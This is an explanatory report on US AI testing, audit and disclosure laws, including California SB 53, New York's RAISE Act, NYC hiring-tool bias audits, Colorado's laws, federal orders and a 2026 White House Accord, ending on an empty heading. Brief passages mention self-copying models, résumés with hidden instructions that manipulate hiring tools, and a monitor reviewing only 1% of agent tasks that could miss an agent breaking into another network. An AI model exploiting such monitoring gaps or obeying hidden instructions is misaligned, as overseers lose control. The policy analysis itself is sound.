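Without an auditor, the authorities depend heavily on employees to tell them when a company has broken its own framework. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed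 them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. A safety researcher who finds that a promised test never took place would be covered, but an engineer on another team who notices the same thing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

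### Penalties and the public record so far

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines in SB 53. They apply when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or when it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks. The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A developer could treat that as a modest cost of releasing a model on time, although a public lawsuit might hurt it more.

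SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic facts and report incidents, but it sets no fine if they fail to do so, because its section on fines does not mention them.

It is too early to judge compliance from official data. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both will publish only anonymised totals, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which companies were involved. Anyone can compare a company's framework with its transparency reports, but outsiders cannot check whether the company ran a test as it described.

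### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York became the next state to pass a law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul asked for amendments before signing it in December 2025. In early 2026, the legislature repealed the original text and replaced it with a version that closely follows California's law.

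The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. None of its ten sections deals with independent audits.

New York's version is stricter than California's in several respects. According to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's framework must describe how the company "approaches" it. A vague framework would be harder to defend in New York, although neither state sets a minimum standard for what the company must do.

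New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. As in California, these reports are exempt from the public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

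New York also requires registration. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a contribution. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner. This is the closest either state comes to requiring a licence, though a developer can register without showing that its model has passed a test.

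A new New York State office, DIGIT, runs the registration system, which opened on 10 November 2026. It can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could probably require companies to give more detail about their tests. Its power to require an outside audit is less clear, because the law's examples of extra duties all concern information. California gave no agency a comparable power over developers' disclosures.

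In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's AI oversight office had just made its first full-time appointment and that Hochul had raised the possibility of requiring a "kill switch". In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce AI laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

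### Audits return in 2026

Illinois went further than both states by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), and it applies from 2027. The rest of the law largely copies SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

The Assembly committee's analysis of a later California bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), describes the audit. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. State authorities can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary.

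An Illinois auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test it had committed to in its framework. The law requires the auditor to determine whether the company complied with its framework, but not whether the commitments in it were sufficient. The auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had complied even if it had committed to very little.

The committee found that lawmakers had repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills, including SB 53, a bill on bias in health care and two on companion chatbots. As of July 2026, no audit requirement for AI had become law in California, though a bill that would require independent audits of automated systems for important decisions about people was still awaiting a vote in the state Senate.

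The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed such requirements. They argued, in a letter that the committee quoted, that AI auditors lacked common standards, professional rules and resources. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the absence of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law.

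California's two new AI laws regulate auditors, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire one. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* therefore overstates what the laws require. The register may remove one argument against a future mandate, because opponents could no longer say that nobody had decided who was qualified.

In July, before the final amendments, SB 813 provided for two sets of standards. A seven-member commission would write minimum standards for judging whether an AI system met existing state law, and advanced standards for judging whether it was safer than the law required, including whether its risks were appropriate to its purpose and the people it affected. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

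The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. The objections have some merit, because a company that needed a different audit in each state would spend more without necessarily becoming safer. OpenAI supported both bills, but also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

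### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace these state laws with a federal one, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges to overturn them.

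A federal law could also require more than the states do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee, it would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year to check compliance and assess whether the company's framework was adequate. The draft would therefore address the weakness in the Illinois audit, but it has no legal force.

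### Does disclosure suit an immature science of testing?

Supporters of disclosure can point out that methods for testing frontier models change quickly. A law that named particular tests might soon force companies to run outdated ones. Under SB 53, each company can improve its methods without waiting for new legislation, and outsiders can compare what different companies do. Anthropic similarly argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which testing standards would work, although it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually.

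The weakness of SB 53's approach is that it gives companies a reason to promise little and to write vague frameworks. A developer that commits to ten outside tests and completes nine has broken the law, while one that promises none and runs none has not.

Companies still have some reasons to write a substantive framework. An empty one may lose them customers or attract criticism, and they are not allowed to mislead the public about their risks. Most of the large American developers have also signed the EU's more specific Code of Practice. But public criticism works only if readers can tell a weak framework from a strong one. SB 53 sets no standard for how companies measure or report their results, even though California's legislature found that "standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary.

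Testing methods for AI are still immature, which is a stronger reason to avoid a fixed pass mark than to avoid outside checks. An auditor can still find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results honestly and gave its evaluators enough access. Illinois has adopted this kind of audit. Judging whether the promised tests were good enough is harder, and requires standards that California has only started to organise.

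Industry opinion has also shifted. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party tests of the most powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's support weakens the claim that frontier developers could not work under a law like SB 1047, which would have barred unreasonably dangerous models without prescribing any tests. It does not prove that the tests are ready, since Anthropic may find such rules easier to afford than smaller competitors would.

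## New York City and Colorado: rules on automated decisions about people

Rules in New York City and Colorado deal directly with discrimination by tools such as hiring software, unlike the state laws on frontier developers. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a ban on using certain hiring tools without an independent bias audit. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required companies to assess the risk of discrimination themselves, but lawmakers replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect.

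### Which tools and employers the New York City law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer or employment agency to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the law does not require the employer to provide one.

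The law covers hiring and promotion for jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, and for fully remote jobs associated with such an office. It also covers employment agencies located in the city. It applies to every stage of screening, not just the final decision. Software that searches a résumé database for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied.

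A tool qualifies only if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

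An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit. If it cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises one of the others to 40%, it no longer needs one, even though the software and the scores are the same.

The employer, not the developer, must have the tool audited. A developer may commission an audit to help its customers, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says the developer is not responsible for having one done. This is partly because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A developer can therefore sell an unaudited tool without breaking the law, though its New York customers may not be able to use it.

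### Who may carry out the audit

An auditor must be able to judge objectively and impartially. The rules disqualify anyone who has helped develop, distribute or use the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

The department does not approve auditors, and the rules do not explicitly prohibit the employer or vendor from paying the auditor's fee. Such payment is usual in outside audits of algorithms, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*.

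Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, although the rules are much more specific about the calculations.

### What the audit calculates

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

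If a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can hide a large difference among the top candidates. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, so women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

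Combining sex and race can reveal disparities that don't appear when each is measured separately. The city's rules include a worked example of a tool that scores "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole but 0.33 for Asian women, because 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men.

Ratios for small groups are unstable. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but they must justify the omission and report the group's size and selection rate.

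The auditor must normally use records of real applicants, which may come from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from. The department has not defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data, but it prohibits auditors from inferring applicants' sex or race.

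### A compulsory audit without a pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The department confirms in its published answers to employers' questions that the law requires no specific action based on the audit results. Under this law, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.33, can keep using the tool.

Other laws still prohibit discrimination. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 may therefore be giving a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. The fine for ignoring the audit law is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, which may look cheaper than complying. But each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so fines at the top rate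 come to about $547,500 a year.

The impact ratio also measures only one kind of failure. A tool that selected people at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1.00 but would be useless for finding good employees. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool is accurate, whether it handles badly scanned résumés or whether applicants can manipulate it with hidden instructions. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The law explicitly requires an independent audit but does not address adversarial testing or failure analysis.

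### Why few published audits do not prove that employers broke the law

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

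These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. If no audit can be found, the employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool has too little influence to qualify, might have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website, or might never have commissioned one. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count compliant employers but not violators, because they do not know which employers the law covers.

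The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so compliance may differ in other parts of the job market. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

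For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about New York City's law between July and December 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

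Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the four-fifths threshold. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits that the students found were below 0.8. Employers may have withheld bad results, or they may have adopted better tools. The interviews support the first explanation but cannot show how common the practice is.

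### What the published audits contain

A later study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), found more low ratios. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies count different things, because an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. Still, the larger collection shows that some employers publish unfavourable results.

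Even a favourable audit result is hard to trust when some applicants' sex or race is unknown. This was the case in 83% of the audits, and the auditor had to leave those applicants out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the results by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of that group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

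Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the reported ratio for women is 0.80. The sex of another 25 applicants is unknown. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 125 women, or 32%, and the ratio falls to 0.64. If all 25 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio rises to 1.04.

Where audits disclosed how many applicants were of unknown background, 70% of the ratios could, in the worst case, have been below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold for flagging a disparity. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

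About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in some of these the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not measure the tool's effects. Random scores would tend to be similar for every group, whatever the real tool did. More than half of all the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest one.

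An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit of data pooled from other employers, which includes none of its own applicants. If it sets a higher cut-off score than those employers did, it could exclude far more people from some groups than the published ratios suggest. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to state how many applicants were in each group. Vendors can use a compulsory audit as advertising even though the law sets no standard that their tools must pass.

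### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement for July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department.

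The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to the Comptroller, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The potential problems are not proven violations, but the gap suggests that the department missed faults visible in public documents.

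The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In January 2026, DLA Piper warned employers to prepare for more investigations. Interviews and demonstrations could help with null compliance, because an employer that claims to be exempt would have to explain how it uses the score. They would not give the city power to reject a biased tool.

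### Colorado's 2024 law: a broad assessment by the companies themselves

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered high-risk AI systems used in decisions about employment, education, housing, credit and similar matters. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination by the system. The duty went further than New York City's, because a company could have violated it by knowingly leaving a biased tool in use.

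Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and complete an annual impact assessment. In it, an employer would have had to describe its hiring tool's purpose, how the tool could discriminate, what the employer had done about that, and how it measured the tool's performance. The assessment comes close to a documented failure analysis, though mainly for discrimination. The employer could write it without having an independent auditor check it.

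The law did not require adversarial testing, but it gave companies a reason to do some. A company accused of a violation could defend itself if it had found and corrected the problem through adversarial testing, user feedback or an internal review. It also had to follow a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### How Colorado replaced the law before it began

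Colorado's 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer.

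Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act's replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee whose recommendations the new law adopted. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though in May Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

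The new law removed the main assurance duties. Companies no longer have to run a risk management programme or write annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law also removed the specific duty to prevent discrimination by AI systems. The new law does not require AI systems to be tested or audited.

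### What developers and deployers must do in Colorado from 2027

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A tool meets this test if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people. An employer could not avoid coverage by giving the software's score slightly less weight than an interview, as it could in New York City.

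A developer must give each deployer the following information:

- the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the kinds of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review where applicable;
- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs to write its own notices.

The developer must also report important updates to deployers and keep records for at least three years. Because the developer has to disclose only known weaknesses, one that has never tested its hiring tool on hidden instructions may have none to disclose, while a competitor that ran the test must report what it found. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires the developer of a hiring tool to test it before release.

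Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role and how to request more information. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must not default to the software's output. This may help an applicant whose résumé the tool misread, but only after they have been turned down for an interview.

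Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be corrected, the company normally gets 60 days to correct it before the attorney general can sue, unless it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision granting this grace period expires in 2030. By 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also adopt rules on the explanations and human reviews.

Developers still have a financial reason to test for bias. Complying with the new law is no defence against a claim under Colorado's discrimination laws, and courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer. A contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination if the tool was used as the developer intended. But this incentive depends on a rejected applicant suspecting discrimination and being able to prove it.

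### One outside measurement or a broad self-assessment

The table compares the three laws. The 2024 Colorado law never took effect, but it is still a useful example of the alternative to New York City's approach.

| Subject | New York City | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Employers and employment agencies | Developers and deployers | Developers and deployers |
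| Adversarial testing | Not addressed | Optional, but could support a defence | Not addressed |
| Independent audit | Required every year | Not required | Not required |
| Written failure analysis | Not addressed | Required for discrimination risks | Not required; developers disclose known limitations |
| Standard for the result | None | Reasonable care | None |
| Who sees the findings | The public sees a summary | The attorney general, on request | Deployers see the known limitations |

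New York City's law required employers to publish figures from their audits, so Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate ratios, find impossible values and compare reports from different years. But the audit can miss almost everything else about a tool. If a hiring tool rejected everyone who had taken a career break to care for a relative, the auditor might see a low ratio for women but would not have to find the cause. If the rule harmed men and women equally, the harm would not show up in the ratio by sex.

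With an impact assessment of the kind Colorado planned, the employer could have examined the tool's purpose, data and limitations together, then found and changed the career-break rule before the tool rejected anyone. But an employer that did not want to find the problem could have written a vague assessment, and nobody outside the company would have seen it unless the attorney general asked for it.

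The experience in New York City also suggests that using an outside auditor is not enough to make an assessment reliable. The auditors who used randomly generated scores could be independent of the employer and still learn nothing about the tool. A stronger law would need rules on the data as well as the auditor. It would also need a way to establish which employers it covers, since an employer can avoid hiring an auditor by declaring itself exempt.

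## The US federal government: from test reports to voluntary audits

No general federal law requires private developers to test an AI system, have it audited or analyse how it might fail before releasing it. Sector rules cover products such as medical devices and cars, and discrimination law applies to hiring tools no matter who builds them. The government came closest to imposing a general duty in 2023, when an executive order required developers of the largest models to report their test results. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Federal agencies must still test the AI they use for important decisions, and six large companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

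### The 2023 order: a duty to report red-team results

President Joe Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a powerful general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

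A company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, the order did not require companies to run tests, but they had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and models that copy themselves.

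The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from companies to assess whether American industry can meet national defence needs. Wilfully refusing to answer is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had not written the act to regulate a civilian technology. The choice of law also limited the order, which let the government demand answers but set no pass mark and gave no official the power to stop a release.

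In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because Congress had never passed it as a law.

### What federal agencies must do with their own AI

The main binding federal rules on testing apply to the government itself. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies use AI. It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration but kept much of its approach. It does not cover national security systems.

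AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A hiring tool would qualify if its ranking largely decides which applicants an agency interviews. If officials read every application and treat the ranking as a minor aid, the agency could argue that the tool is not high-impact. Employers in New York City can make a similar argument.

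An agency must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, possible effects on rights, costs, an independent review and who accepts the risk |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and declining performance after launch |
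| Training | Train the people who operate the system |
| Human oversight | Keep suitable human control and a way to limit harm if the system fails |
| Appeals | Give affected people a route to human review where appropriate |
| Feedback | Consult users and the public where appropriate |

The testing duty also covers software that an agency buys. If the vendor will not share its code, model or data, the agency must test in other ways, such as by querying the system and studying its answers. A companion memorandum on purchasing directs agencies to write contracts that let them meet these duties. A developer that wants federal customers may therefore have to cooperate with tests that no law requires when it sells to private customers.

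The memorandum does not name adversarial testing among the minimum practices, so an agency could test a hiring tool on ordinary résumés and never on résumés with hidden instructions. The impact assessment covers some of what a documented failure analysis would, but it does not require the agency to list and rank the ways the system could fail. The independent reviewer can work for the same agency but must not have helped develop the system. An agency official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

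Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Small pilot projects can also be exempt.

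Public evidence of compliance comes mainly from the agencies' own yearly AI inventories, in which they state whether they have tested and assessed each high-impact system. They do not have to publish the test results, so an outsider can find a missing test more easily than a poor one. Under the 2024 memorandum, the budget office gave agencies up to a year longer for roughly 200 uses of AI, which suggests that they struggle to meet such deadlines. No outside body has to verify the inventories, and a person harmed by an untested system cannot sue under the memorandum.

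### The NIST framework: a method without a mandate

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary for private developers. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the system's purpose and possible harms, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds.

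For the hiring tool, a developer would identify who a wrong ranking could harm and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It would then measure accuracy, bias and resistance to attack, before and after release. The framework recommends that assessors include internal experts who did not build the system, outsiders, or both. Finally, the developer would decide whether to release the tool. A 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends red teaming.

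A developer that followed all this advice would do some version of adversarial testing, independent assessment and failure analysis. But NIST deliberately let each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, and it does not certify anyone. A company can say it "aligns with" the framework after adopting only the parts that suit it.

The framework can gain legal force when another law refers to it. Colorado's abandoned 2024 law, for example, would have made it part of a defence. A state that relies on the framework also accepts that federal officials can rewrite it. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, called for NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

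### Government tests that companies can decline

The government also tests some models itself, with the developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the center, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

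On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). Under the framework, the government can examine such a model's national security risks for up to a month before its public release (Newsday, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had to "redo something it hastily dismantled", according to O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press. PPC Land (2026) likewise describes the new process as closely mirroring Biden's, but the resemblance is only partial. The 2023 order required companies to report their own tests, and the government did not necessarily examine the model itself. Under the 2026 order, federal experts can examine the model directly if the developer agrees, which could reveal dangers that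 the company missed or left out of a report.

Outsiders also found it hard to judge the new reviews because the government had kept the framework confidential. In a letter dated 9 September and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release it. Keeping the details of a biological weapons test secret is reasonable, because they could help an attacker. There seems to be less reason to withhold which models qualify, what the government tests for, and what it does with a bad result.

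### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The text is two pages long, including the signatures.

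Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
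- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord set no deadlines, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some after a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

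**The company decides what the auditor checks it against.** The external auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). For example, a company may intend its monitoring system to review 1% of the tasks that its AI agents carry out inside the company. If the system reliably does so, it operates as intended, even if 1% is far too little to catch an agent that breaks into another network. An auditor of company accounts has a firmer basis, because the company did not write the accounting rules.

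The minimum standards due in January could help, but they are internal to each company, and the auditors are due to be hired a month earlier. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common safety standards. If those become specific, an auditor could judge a company against them rather than against its own intentions. The Accord does not mention adversarial testing or written failure analysis, although an auditor would almost certainly need evidence from an attack to judge a defence against one.

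The company chooses its own auditor. The published wording requires the auditor to be independent but does not define independence, limit fees or require the company to change auditors after some years. It also allows the company to use an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. An evaluator may test one behaviour of a model in depth without examining whether the company's controls work as a whole.

The board committee reads the report. The Accord does not require the company to give the report to the government or publish any part of it, though the signatories expect the four layers to give customers and the public confidence. In Illinois, by contrast, state authorities will receive the full report and the public will receive a summary.

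The Accord sets no penalty for a breach. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that publicly claimed to have an auditor when it had none might face a lawsuit for deceiving customers or investors. Deception would be much harder to prove if the company had hired a weak auditor or responded slowly to a report.

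The board committee is the strongest part of the design, because directors can order a company to change and cannot easily claim ignorance of a problem that an auditor has reported to them in writing. However, the Accord does not require a favourable audit before a model's release, so a company could launch a model before its auditor had finished without breaking any of its commitments.

The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration prefers, for now, to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, and that the vice president praised this position on the day of the signing.

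### What outside evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

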